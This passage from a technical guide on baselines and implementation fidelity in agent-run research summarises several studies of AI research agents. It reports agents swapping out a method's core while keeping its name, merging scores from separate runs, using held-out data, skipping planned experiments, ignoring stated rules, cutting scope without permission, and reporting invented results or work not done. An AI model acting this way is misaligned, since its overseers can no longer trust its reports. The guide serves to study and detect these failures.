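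A plot of the best validation score against the number of trials shows whether the budget was large enough. One batch of trials is enough to draw it, as long as no trial's settings depended on earlier results. Sort the $N$ scores from lowest to highest as $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(N)}$. The average best score among $k$ trials drawn at random from the batch is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, v_{(i)}$$

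The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ trials in which $v_{(i)}$ is the highest score. Suppose that, across five learning rates, the baseline reaches validation accuracies of 88.0, 89.2, 90.1, 90.6 and 91.0%, and the new method reaches 90.2, 90.9, 91.1, 91.2 and 91.4%.

| Trials for each method | Baseline, average best | New method, average best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.78% | 90.96% | 1.18 |
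| 2 | 90.52% | 91.23% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 90.79% | 91.31% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 90.92% | 91.36% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 91.00% | 91.40% | 0.40 |

The gap shrinks by two thirds as the number of trials grows, because the baseline is more sensitive to its learning rate. A researcher who can run only one trial might reasonably prefer the new method for that reason, but being less sensitive to the learning rate is different from reaching a higher accuracy. An agent that gives the new method five trials and the baseline one would report a gap of 1.62 points on average. The baseline's accuracy is still rising slightly at five trials, so a larger search might narrow the gap further.

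Learning curves, which plot the loss on training and validation data as training proceeds, help explain a low score. If the training loss hardly moves from the start, the network isn't learning, perhaps because the learning rate is wrong or the inputs and labels no longer match. If the validation loss is still falling when training stops, the baseline needed more training. If the validation loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the network is overfitting, and an earlier checkpoint may do better.

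The stopping point for both the new method and the baseline should be chosen on validation data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the code for NeuMF chose the number of training epochs on the test set, and that the code for MCRec picked the best epoch on the test set separately for each metric. If only the new method's stopping point were chosen on the test set, the new method would have an advantage that doesn't appear in the list of settings.

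### Building strong simple baselines automatically

Tuning someone else's method is tedious, and reviewers rarely have time to build a baseline of their own. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could build baselines instead. They collected 36 prediction tasks from studies that had introduced deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs without the answers, then wrote one script that could run for up to 30 minutes.

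The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, and the baselines were simple mostly because the agent had no graphics processor or pretrained models. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes LightGBM, and 47 used PyTorch, so some of these simple baselines used neural networks. A separate program scored the predictions outside the agent's container.

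To compare tasks with different metrics, Ellington and colleagues measured how much of the published method's advantage over a trivial predictor the new baseline recovered:

$$\text{baseline strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep learning}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

If the trivial predictor scores 60%, the baseline 88.5% and the deep-learning method 90%, the baseline achieves 28.5 points of the method's 30-point gain over the trivial predictor, so the baseline strength is 95%. This result depends on the choice of trivial predictor. If a better rule of thumb scored 80%, the same baseline would have a strength of 85%.

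The agent made five independent attempts at each task. The median strength across tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the median attempt matched or beat the published deep-learning score. Twenty-three of the 180 attempts produced no valid score. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. The baselines recovered less than half of the advantage on six tasks, all of which supplied raw sequences, structure strings or atomic coordinates instead of a table of features.

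Giving the agent more time helped only a little. On nine tasks, the mean strength was 0.88 for a single 30-minute attempt and 0.96 for up to five hours of repeated improvement. With so few tasks, the difference was not statistically significant. The extra time may not explain all of the difference, because only the five-hour runs had access to task descriptions that often stated the published score.

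The agent was mostly learning from the data, not remembering these studies. On the same nine tasks, removing the text of the paper lowered the median strength only from 0.88 to about 0.82, while removing the training data lowered it to 0.17. The agent may still have remembered which kinds of model work well on a familiar dataset, which this test would not detect.

The comparison is also weak because Ellington and colleagues used the published deep-learning scores without rerunning those methods under the same budget. Some of the 12 matches could therefore reflect differences in how they rebuilt the task. For most tasks in the main experiment, the agent could also read the published score, though not the test answers. A match is a good reason to rerun the deep-learning method alongside the simple one, but it doesn't by itself prove that the published method adds nothing.

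For experiments run by research agents, the main advantage is that a separate agent can build the baseline. If that agent never sees the new method, it can't choose a baseline to make the method look good. Its script takes 30 minutes, compared with days for the agent research.

### What working baseline code fixes

Garikaparthi and colleagues prevent many baseline errors in ResearchGym by supplying the data, the evaluation code and working baselines. They also put each withheld method back into its repository and reproduced the paper's reported scores with small deviations. This is good evidence that the data and evaluation code work, but it does not test every baseline.

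With the baselines fixed in this way, an agent built on GPT-5 beat the strongest supplied baseline on the main task in only one of 15 runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that win as an 11.5% improvement, which is the average of a score 31% above the baseline on one metric and a score 8% below it on another.

Agents don't always run the baseline code they are given. In ResearchGym, they often committed to a method without first replicating the baseline. One agent working on a reinforcement-learning task, where a program learns by trial and error, kept writing that its results would improve. At one point its average return was about 17, while the baseline's was 3,395. Running the supplied baseline through the same pipeline would have shown whether the problem was in the new method or the setup.

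Agents can also make the comparison unfair after being given a good baseline. Some changed several things at once or altered the evaluation, so successive results were no longer comparable. In a task on matching images with text, an agent built one configuration that scored 79.0% at finding text for an image and another that scored 79.3% at finding an image for text. Each scored 0.1% in the opposite direction. The agent reported the two high scores as if one method had achieved both, and Garikaparthi and colleagues discarded the result.

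Tuning may also be unequal. The baseline scores come from the source papers, while the agent can call the grading program during its run and keep improving its own method. It averaged 8.4 attempts at the main task per run. With only one win in 15, this advantage evidently didn't produce many false successes, but a stronger agent could gain more from it.

The supplied baselines also depend on what the original paper chose, so if that paper left out a strong simple method, the benchmark will too. Comparing an agent only with the published best method can hide the fact that it scored below the baseline. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, which is 91% of the published method's 88.0% but lower than the supplied baseline's 86.8%.

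### When an untuned baseline is legitimate

Some baselines, such as the most-popular rule and the persistence forecast, have nothing to tune. They are meant to show how hard a task is.

Default settings are also fair when an experiment compares how well two packages work for the many people who use software as it comes. Both methods must then run with their defaults. The inventor of a new method has often chosen its "defaults" by trying several values on the same dataset, so they are already tuned to it. Testing both methods on data that wasn't used to choose either set of defaults avoids this problem.

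Reusing settings from an earlier paper is reasonable if they were tuned for the same data and evaluation. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reused settings this way for most of the neural methods. Reuse becomes doubtful when the data change. An ablation can also keep its settings fixed if the researcher wants to know what one component contributes to a particular configuration. In the penalty experiment, turning the penalty off without retuning the learning rate shows what the penalty contributes to that configuration, but not how well the best classifier without a penalty would do.

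An untuned baseline is least of a problem when it wins. If a default nearest-neighbour method beats a carefully tuned neural network, tuning the nearest-neighbour method would probably widen its lead, so the lack of tuning doesn't undermine the conclusion that it is better. The load-forecasting agent, however, claimed that its model had beaten the LSTM baseline, and every weakness in the LSTM made that claim easier to reach.

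Tuning can be impractical, for example when a single training run takes weeks. The agent can give both methods the same small number of tuning runs, or tune both on a smaller version of the task and carry the settings over. If it can do neither, it should report how many settings it tried for each method and claim only that the new method beat the baseline as configured.

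## How agents leave out or replace steps of a method

An agent can spoil a comparison by using a weak baseline or by never running the method it was supposed to test. The second failure often starts with an ordinary obstacle, such as a run that takes too long, and the agent's workaround removes part of the method.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research in enough detail to show how agents leave out or replace steps. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas and hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, revised failed projects and outlined papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the experiments and ran them on a cloud service. Three of the four projects failed. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid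 submissions. Trehan and Chopra identified the failures by observation and did not count them, and the models date from 2025, so the cases are good evidence of how omissions arise but not of how often current agents make them.

### A timeout that removed the tree search

One project proposed Stochastic-DTS (DTS stands for "differentiable tree search"), a method for planning in environments where chance affects the outcome. It would train a world model and a tree search together. The world model is a network that predicts what follows from each action, and the tree search uses those predictions to look ahead through branching sequences of actions. Errors in the resulting plans would pass back through the search and adjust the world model.

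The planner that Claude Code wrote could handle only one state at a time, but the training loop passed it a whole batch. This caused indexing errors and multiplied the work by the batch size, so the run completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. At that rate it would have needed more than 100 hours, but the limit was six hours.

Claude Code treated the slow run as an error in the method. It removed the tree search, which was the point of the project, and rewrote the training script around an actor-critic approach, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good each situation is. It described the new version as "vastly more efficient" and noted that the parts still trained jointly.

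The agent kept the script name `train_s_dts.py` and the method name Stochastic-DTS, so a reader of the results would have seen the original name. The code and the agent's messages about the rewrite showed the swap. The evaluation agent caught it and called the name "a misnomer for the actual implemented algorithm."

No one could have detected the swap from the scores, because both the new method and the baseline had a failure rate of zero on FrozenLake, a small game about crossing an icy grid without falling into a hole. A planner can get the same score with or without a tree search on a task this easy. The agent also ran only one seed.

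The plan was partly at fault. It set a search depth of 50,000 and assumed one GPU would be enough, although two researchers Trehan and Chopra consulted had warned about the cost or complexity. The experiment as specified did not fit the limits, so Claude Code had to either stop and report this or change the experiment. If it had reduced the depth and said so, the experiment would at least have kept a tree search.

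### Less data, shorter training and skeleton code

An agent that runs out of memory can often keep the specified method. If a batch of 256 images doesn't fit, the agent can compute gradients on two batches of 128 and average them before updating the weights, which gives the same update for most networks. Halving the width and height of the images also avoids the error, but it leaves the network with a quarter of the pixels. Similarly, if a run is too long for one session, the agent can save checkpoints and continue in a second. Cutting training from 100 epochs to ten would also fit the time limit, but it changes the experiment, as shrinking the images does. Such changes are often one-line edits.

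When an agent reduces the image size or epoch count, the new value appears in the script and usually in the log. A reader of the report sees only a score unless the agent mentions the reduction, as the robotic-grasping agent in Fei and colleagues' collection did.

Limits on the length of the code can have the same effect. Another of Trehan and Chopra's projects was about Hanabi, a cooperative card game with limited communication. The agent had to write the complete experiment as a single Python file, and on two runs it produced only a sketch. A comment in one file described it as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation of the plan" (MVP means minimum viable product). The other file included a warning not to expect impressive scores. Anyone who opened the files would have seen these comments, but they would not have appeared in a results table built from the output.

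Trehan and Chopra also saw the agent switch to a "sample" or "test" mode during long tasks. A small trial is good practice before an expensive run, but the agent has skipped a step if it never does the full run and puts the trial's numbers in the table. You can check for this using the launch command and the number of rows in the results file.

### Habits from training data

Popular libraries and datasets appear far more often in a language model's training data than specialised ones, and the model tends to use them even when the instructions ask for something else. Trehan and Chopra saw this behaviour repeatedly across their projects and presume that it comes from memorised patterns, though they did not test the cause.

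In the Hanabi project, the agent installed a well-known DeepMind library that is no longer maintained. Trehan and Chopra told it to use an alternative. Whenever an unrelated error came up, the agent attributed it to the alternative and switched back.

A similar habit ruined a project on Dreamer, an established method that trains a world model partly by having it reconstruct each image pixel by pixel. The new version would compare the reconstruction with the original image through CLIP, a pretrained network that relates images to text, so that the model would focus more on what an image shows and less on fine visual detail. The original Dreamer code used TensorFlow, but the prompt mentioned "modern ML practices", so the agent rewrote the baseline in PyTorch.

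The experiment that came out of this had several faults:

- The rewritten code passed zeros to the model in place of the real rewards, so the part that estimates future reward had nothing to learn from.
- A call to `.detach()`, a PyTorch command that stops gradients, cut the new loss off from the part of the model that redraws images. The script could compute the loss, but the loss could not train that part, much like the penalty that never reaches the training loss in the earlier example.
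- The plan called for training on fixed recordings of random play, although Dreamer has to collect new experience as it learns.

The baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks, but the agent announced that it had validated the hypothesis because the new method matched the baseline. The match was no evidence for the new loss, since the pipeline contained only dummy rewards. The evaluation agent that examined the experiment rated its implementation fidelity "Low".

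The project that ended in publication had a milder version of the problem. It tested whether a chatbot's answers vary more in meaning when someone is trying to trick it into a harmful reply. Some prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, have a separate context field, but the agent at first loaded only the standard prompt field. An error like this doesn't crash the code, and a paper with it could still truthfully name HarmBench as its dataset.

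### Instructions lost during a long run

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a run exceeds this limit, the harness usually compresses the older part into a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may omit a rule from the first hour or state it only vaguely.

Trehan and Chopra noticed that their coding agent set its own values instead of looking up the planned ones, most often for baselines, which have many settings to track. It also put comments next to the values it chose. Trehan and Chopra then added a configuration file and a reminder in every task prompt, but the agent still sometimes used its own values. Finding such a change requires comparing the numbers in the script with those in the plan, and the comments make this harder because they make an invented setting look deliberate. A reader who sees the baseline's name in the paper can't tell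 that the agent improvised its settings.

The two trials by Kirgis and colleagues show the same problem in newer models. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and a deadline of five days, later extended to six. The agents worked on researchers' unpublished questions, and those researchers gave the resulting papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

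The agents had rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach, how long the paper and abstract could be, and which review tools to use. According to the logs, they acknowledged these rules early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review that each had been given. Readers can easily see that a paper is too long, but if an agent forgot a rule about seeds or validation data, they might not be able to tell from the finished paper.

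Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift to context that degrades during compaction, but their own runs give some reason to doubt that this explains all of it. A bug in the harness forced 14 session resets in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost accumulated context each time. The run with 14 resets had the same kinds of failure as the other, and the researchers judged its paper to be no worse. Two runs on different questions are too few to be conclusive, but an agent may also give too little weight to a rule that is still in its context.

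### Planned experiments that never run

In one of these trials, on the personality traits of language models, the agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. The first looked promising in a quick test, so the agent dropped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had required the agent to wait at least 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent rated its exploration sufficient. The agent finished with almost two thirds of its token budget unspent, so it didn't drop the two methods for lack of resources.

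When the other trial was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate only after most of the money was gone.

An agent can also skip a planned run by accident, as when the agent in Lee and colleagues' study left four experiments out of its launch script. In either case, the plan lists an experiment that has no log or output file. The table looks complete to a reader who has only the paper, because nothing marks the missing rows.

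The agent can then report the missing step as done in its write-up. Trehan and Chopra found that their pipeline evaluated experiments from summary files written during the run instead of from the raw logs. An agent can copy a step from the plan into a summary, and then into the methods section, without running any code for it. This may have happened in the historical study described earlier, where the agent reported a catalogue of statements that its code did not contain. The agent could also have invented the catalogue while writing.

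The penalty experiment could go wrong by any of these routes:

| What the agent does | Trace in the files | What the report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the network with a simpler classifier after a timeout | An earlier version of the script, and a message about the rewrite | The name of the original network |
| Trains on a tenth of the images after a memory error | A line that cuts the dataset, and the number of examples in the log | The name of the dataset, which suggests all of it |
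| Forgets after compaction that tuning must use validation data | The rule in the first prompt, and test scores in the tuning log | "We tuned the learning rate" |
| Uses AdamW out of habit | No setting for weight decay in the script, so the default applies | "Baseline without penalty" |
| Never schedules the run with the penalty at zero | An entry in the plan with no output file | A table without that row |
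| Stops after one seed and writes up the plan | One training log instead of five | "Averages over five seeds" |

The AdamW row is the hardest to spot in the code, because the trace is a line that isn't there.

### Failure classes in FIRE-Bench

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark by Wang, Bai and colleagues, sorts such failures into classes. Each of its 30 main tasks comes from a published study of how language models behave. The agent receives the research question, the data and the evaluation criteria, but not the study's method or conclusion, and must design and run its own experiment. A grading model splits the agent's conclusions and the published finding into separate claims. The score, called F1, combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with the share of the published claims it found. In runs mostly from August 2025, the best of four agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet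 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100.

Four of the classes concern skipped or altered steps:

- **Method deviation:** the agent uses a different method from the original researchers, for example one without an essential control.
- **Unsound implementation:** the code has a fault that corrupts the results, such as failing to extract the final answers.
- **Too few samples:** the agent runs the experiment on only a handful of cases. The benchmark's name for this is "laziness".
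- **Premature termination:** the agent finishes the plan or the scripts and stops without running the experiment.

Wang and colleagues report that the planning stage of research, which covers method deviation and answering the wrong question, accounts for 73.6% of errors. Analysis accounts for 17.8%, execution (which includes small samples and early stopping) for 5.6%, and implementation for 3.0%.

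The figures don't show that agents rarely write unfaithful code. The agents never saw the original method, so they had no written method to follow and broke no instruction by deviating from it. The counting also favours planning errors over coding errors. A language model assigned each error to the stage where it first arose, and the researchers then reviewed its choices, so if an agent chose the wrong design and also made a coding mistake, the error would count under planning.

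*FIRE-Bench*'s main example of method deviation shows how much one missing step can matter. The original study asked whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, then added a single racial label and compared the predictions for otherwise identical notes. *FIRE-Bench* reports that the agents skipped the removal, so a note could contain both a label and hints of the patient's background that conflicted with it. Two of the four agents scored zero in all three runs.

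The appendix reproduces an agent's summary of its work on the same question, and the summary lists removing race cues among the steps carried out. This conflicts with the statement that every agent skipped that step. The agent's code may have done the step badly or not at all, or the statement may be too strong. The summary alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Which shortcuts are acceptable?

Some substitutions are harmless because they leave the experiment the same. In the penalty experiment, an agent might leave the penalty out of the loss and instead shrink every weight slightly at each step. With plain gradient descent the two are identical. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_j$ the gradient of the average error, one step with the penalty is

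$$w_j \;\leftarrow\; w_j - \eta\,(g_j + 0.02\,w_j) \;=\; (1 - 0.02\,\eta)\,w_j - \eta\,g_j$$

The right-hand side multiplies the weight by a number just below one and then takes an ordinary step. With Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, adding a penalty to the loss is no longer equivalent to shrinking the weights directly. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less than the others, while direct shrinking reduces all weights by the same proportion. Whether replacing one with the other is a harmless simplification or changes the method can therefore depend on the script, and an agent that considers the replacement harmless should still report it.

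The jailbreak paper from Trehan and Chopra's pipeline clearly discloses a compromise in its method. Semantic entropy (SE) measures how much answers vary in meaning, and the established way to compute it checks whether the answers imply one another. The agents instead grouped answers by numerical similarity, which takes less computation. The abstract states this and limits its negative conclusion to "this SE variant". One reviewer still listed the difference as a weakness.

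An agent can disclose only the problems it notices, though. A FIRE-Bench agent studying whether models can correct their own answers was allowed 300 calls per model. It used 270, testing 30 questions from each of three datasets with one answer and two revisions per question. It reported the small sample, so readers can work out that GPT-3.5's drop from 83% to 80% on school mathematics came from a single question. But the agent did not comment on how strange it was that GPT-4o, the stronger model, got only 63% of the same kind of problem right on its first attempt. This suggests a faulty baseline, perhaps because the script failed to read some of the answers. The agent's most striking finding, that self-correction lifts GPT-4o from 63% to 97%, depends on that baseline, and the original study had found that models cannot reliably correct themselves without outside feedback.

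One defence of agents is that human researchers often cut scope too, including in the studies that document agents' shortcuts. Trehan and Chopra reduced their evaluation to two checkpoints to meet the conference deadline. Wang and colleagues left Claude Code out of a ten-task extension of their benchmark to save money. Even the evaluation agent that caught the missing tree search called the replacement "a pragmatic and technically sound choice" and asked only for transparent documentation.

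The defence works for cuts that still let the experiment test the method. Running two seeds instead of five makes the test weaker, but an experiment on tree search that leaves out the tree search doesn't test the method at all. Disclosure also matters, and both research teams reported what they had cut. Human researchers don't always do this, as the audit of recommender systems showed.

Unreported changes may be harder to find out about from an agent than from a person. A researcher who dropped a step can usually explain it months later. An agent drafting a paper may be working from a compressed summary that no longer mentions the change, or from the notes of another agent that never recorded it. It can then describe the full method as if every step had been carried out, without intending to mislead, and when asked what it did, it may only repeat the plan.

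## How often frontier agents make these errors

Two large studies from 2026 found these errors in most of the work they examined. AutoResearchEval (Fei et al., August) covers 800 runs by eight agents, and *Into the Unknown* (Lee et al., October) covers 135 papers written by nine agents.

Studies differ on whether better models help. Fei and colleagues found unsupported claims at similar rates in every agent and doubt that stronger models will get rid of them. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed an integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six other agents never passed.

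### 800 runs on open questions

Fei and colleagues built their tasks from published papers. They started with 5,878 from nine fields, dropped those that an agent couldn't investigate with code and public data, and ended up with 100 tasks in seven fields. Each task describes what researchers already believed and what they could not explain, but doesn't prescribe a method or include the published answer. In 30 of the tasks, the agent works towards a measurable target, such as the best published score. The other 70 are open-ended, so the agent has no measure of its progress.

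Each agent attempted each task once, with a four-hour limit. Six of the eight agents used the Claude Code harness with different models. The other two were GPT-5 mini in OpenAI's Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI.

A judge (a model or agent that grades another agent's work) then reviewed each run's code, data, logs and report. This judge used Claude Opus 5 and largely agreed with human experts on a sample of 50 runs. It listed problems with the evidence for each, and a second pass assigned each problem to one of 45 failure patterns or to none. A run counts towards a pattern if the judge considered at least one instance of it established.

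| Failure pattern | Runs where the judge considered it established | Runs where the judge raised it with reservations |
|---|---|---|
| The code departs from the stated method | 577 (72.1%) | 66 (8.3%) |
| The report makes claims that trace to no run | 484 (60.5%) | 102 (12.8%) |
| Strong baselines or proper ablations are missing | 374 (46.8%) | 163 (20.4%) |
| The report contains invented steps or citations | 312 (39.0%) | 65 (8.1%) |
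| The agent finds a serious flaw and leaves it uncorrected | 660 (82.5%) | 31 (3.9%) |

One departure from the stated method occurred in a run on gravitational waves. The agent claimed to use an advanced published calculation of the energy lost by an orbiting pair of objects, but its code instead added a polynomial with coefficients the agent had typed in. The agent then concluded that the advanced calculation was "strictly mandatory" for LISA, a planned space-based detector, although it had never loaded any results from that calculation.

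The untraceable claims include numbers that contradict the agent's own files. In one run, GPT-5 mini removed half of a small neural network's connections and reported that the network then used about 596 picojoules of energy. The results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal. The agent apparently halved the figure while writing the report, assuming that hardware would skip the missing connections.

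### What the baseline and self-review figures measure

The 46.8% figure for missing baselines and ablations is only a rough guide to how often agents use weak baselines. It combines two faults, so it includes runs with a good baseline but no ablation. It may also leave out some broken baselines, because Fei and colleagues present the load-forecasting run with the failed LSTM as an example of a different pattern, in which an agent ignores evidence against its conclusion.

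One run labeled with the baseline pattern has no obvious baseline fault, though the agent used its time poorly. It had to recover the physical parameters behind six sets of data, and its score was the average over the six. One set scored −12.1, which pulled the average down. The agent noticed this and made one failed attempt to fix it, then raised a different set from 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by just 0.07. The rate also depends on how strict the count is, and it rises to 67.1% if the runs where the judge had reservations are included.

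The 82.5% for uncorrected flaws partly reflects the prompt. It told agents to reread their report as a sceptical reviewer and add a section naming its weakest point, but it didn't ask them to revise the report afterwards. An agent could therefore follow the prompt fully and leave the weakness it named uncorrected. The figure doesn't show what agents would do if asked for a corrected report.

Still, some of the flaws were serious enough that the conclusion should have changed. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 reported that a molecular model favoured one of two mirror-image forms by about 2.0 kcal/mol, while a control showed no preference. In its review, the agent noted that the control was bound to show exactly zero, because the sampling gave both forms identical sets of positions, and that single energy values scattered by about 9 kcal/mol, several times the effect. In its conclusion, the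 agent still called the 2.0 figure "robust", and the grader gave the run full marks.

### Differences between the eight agents

Each agent made 100 runs, so its counts are also percentages.

| Model | Code departs from method | Untraceable claims | Missing baselines or ablations | Uncorrected flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 49 | 47 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 46 | 46 | 82 |
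| GLM-5.2 | 70 | 51 | 36 | 84 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75 | 61 | 36 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82 | 68 | 51 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 87 | 77 | 46 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 66 | 48 | 87 |

No agent comes close to being free of these errors. GPT-5 mini has the lowest count for code that departs from the method, but this may not mean it was more careful. The judge found that it gave up early in 44 of its runs, far more than any other agent, and there are fewer chances to find a discrepancy in a run with little code.

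Fei and colleagues write that unsupported claims appear "at nearly the same rate in all eight systems". They group five patterns under that name, including untraceable claims and code that departs from the method. The total for these patterns is similar across systems, ranging from 2.9 per run for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 to 3.5 for Qwen3.7 Max. Invented evidence, such as made-up sources and results, varies much more, from 0.34 patterns per run for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1.33 for GPT-5 mini.

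Within the group of unsupported claims, though, the two patterns that matter most for implementation fidelity vary considerably between agents. Depending on the agent, code departs from the method in 54 to 87 of 100 runs, and claims are untraceable in 46 to 77. With 100 runs each, two equally good agents would rarely differ by more than about 14 points by chance. All eight agents therefore have the problem, but the data don't show that they have it to the same degree.

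### 135 papers on directions set by scientists

Lee and colleagues gave their agents much more guidance. Ten current and former scientists at US national laboratories proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. About half of the follow-ups are exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

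The agents received the original paper's code and data, internet access and, where needed, eight GPUs. They had no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness started it again and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds. Submissions took 14.4 hours on average.

Lee and colleagues graded submissions with rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a judge checks one at a time. The integrity rubric requires, among other things, that reported values trace to recorded outputs and that the described method matches the code. The task description states all of these requirements in advance. A judge built on GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and a requirement counted as met only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. A submission that misses one requirement fails the whole rubric.

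Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity rubric. The reasons overlap:

- 90 had a mismatch between the paper and its code
- 85 reported numbers that contradict the recorded evidence
- 68 claimed work that the agent had not done
- 23 used held-out data during development
- 21 contained misleading comparisons or conclusions
- 15 misreported baseline results
- 2 presented hard-coded results as computed ones

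No submission met the scientists' conditions in full. Of the 21 that passed the integrity rubric, only one, by GPT-6 Astra, included everything the task required. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in the same 135 submissions, also reports that 21 passed, but it uses the same judge and rubric, so this isn't independent confirmation.

| Model | Submissions passing the integrity rubric, of 15 | Integrity requirements met | Paper and code don't match | Claims work not done | Misreports a baseline |
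|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 0 | 65% | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 11 | 11 | 4 |

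### Baselines that agents did not reproduce

Agents rarely misreported a baseline, and 12 of the 15 cases came from the three open-weight models, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Agents failed much more often to reproduce a baseline as the task required, with 69 failures in 120 submissions from eight agents. GPT-6 Astra failed in 5 of its 15 submissions. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 8 each, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in 9, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 in 11.

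These failures happened even though the agents had the original code and could take another day to run it if they needed to. An integrity check won't catch all of them, because an agent can honestly report that it never reproduced the baseline and still have a weak comparison. GPT-6 Astra misreported no baselines, but a third of its submissions did not meet the baseline requirements.

### A hand audit of 64 trajectories

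Lee and colleagues read a random sample of 64 trajectories to find out why submissions fell short. They looked for three habits, and one trajectory could show more than one.

In 58 of the 64 trajectories, the agent checked its own work too leniently, for instance by treating a narrow test as proof that it had met a broad requirement. The completion check in which the agent overlooked four planned experiments is one of these cases. In 21 trajectories, the agent cut the scope of the work without permission by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or narrowing the objective.

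In 34 trajectories, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but did not fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, developed a method that beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but lost when trained on all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also missed its target for data efficiency and did worse on all three additional materials. It then wrote the paper around these results. The agent failed to complete the task, but concealing the results would have been much more harmful. Some human researchers would also have stopped there and published a negative finding.

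The audit may provide little evidence about the best agents. Lee and colleagues say the sample covers all nine agents, but they also say it came from 105 submissions, which is the number seven agents would produce. The list of models in their description of the set-up omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the sample may include few runs from either.

### Do stronger models make fewer errors?

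The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Fei and colleagues did not test any of the three models that passed the integrity rubric. They did test Claude Opus 4.8, which was also in the later study, and earlier versions of that study's DeepSeek and GLM models. Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer DeepSeek and GLM models all did badly in the later study. The six agents that never passed the rubric met a fairly narrow range of 54% to 67% of the integrity requirements. Both studies therefore find broadly similar problems in agents up to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, and their disagreement is about the models that came after it.

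The all-or-nothing scoring makes the later improvement look larger. Suppose a rubric has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability $p$. The agent then passes the rubric with probability $p^{20}$:

$$0.978^{20} \approx 0.64 \qquad\qquad 0.65^{20} \approx 0.0002$$

An agent that meets 97.8% of the requirements would pass most of the time, and one that meets 65% would almost never. But the scoring explains only part of the gap. When Lee and colleagues lowered the passing threshold to 90% of the requirements, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 9 each. The other six agents still passed on none.

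Fifteen submissions per agent is a small sample. GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of 15, so the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is about 45% to 92%. For each of the six weakest agents, which had no passes, the interval is zero to about 22%. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over it could be due to chance, because a gap at least that large would occur about 14% of the time if the two were equally good.

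#### Newer models

The comparison between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 is the best evidence that the model matters. Both ran in the same kind of harness on the same 15 tasks, and the same judge graded them. Claude Opus 5 met 60% of the integrity requirements and Claude Opus 5.5 met 90%. The number of submissions with mismatches between paper and code fell from 12 to 5. Newer versions aren't always better, though, since Claude Opus 5 met slightly fewer integrity requirements than Claude Opus 4.8.

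#### Stated rules

Fei and colleagues argue that stronger models won't fix unsupported claims, because agents can already compare their reports with their files but nothing requires them to. If this is right, telling agents to make the comparison should help even without a better model.

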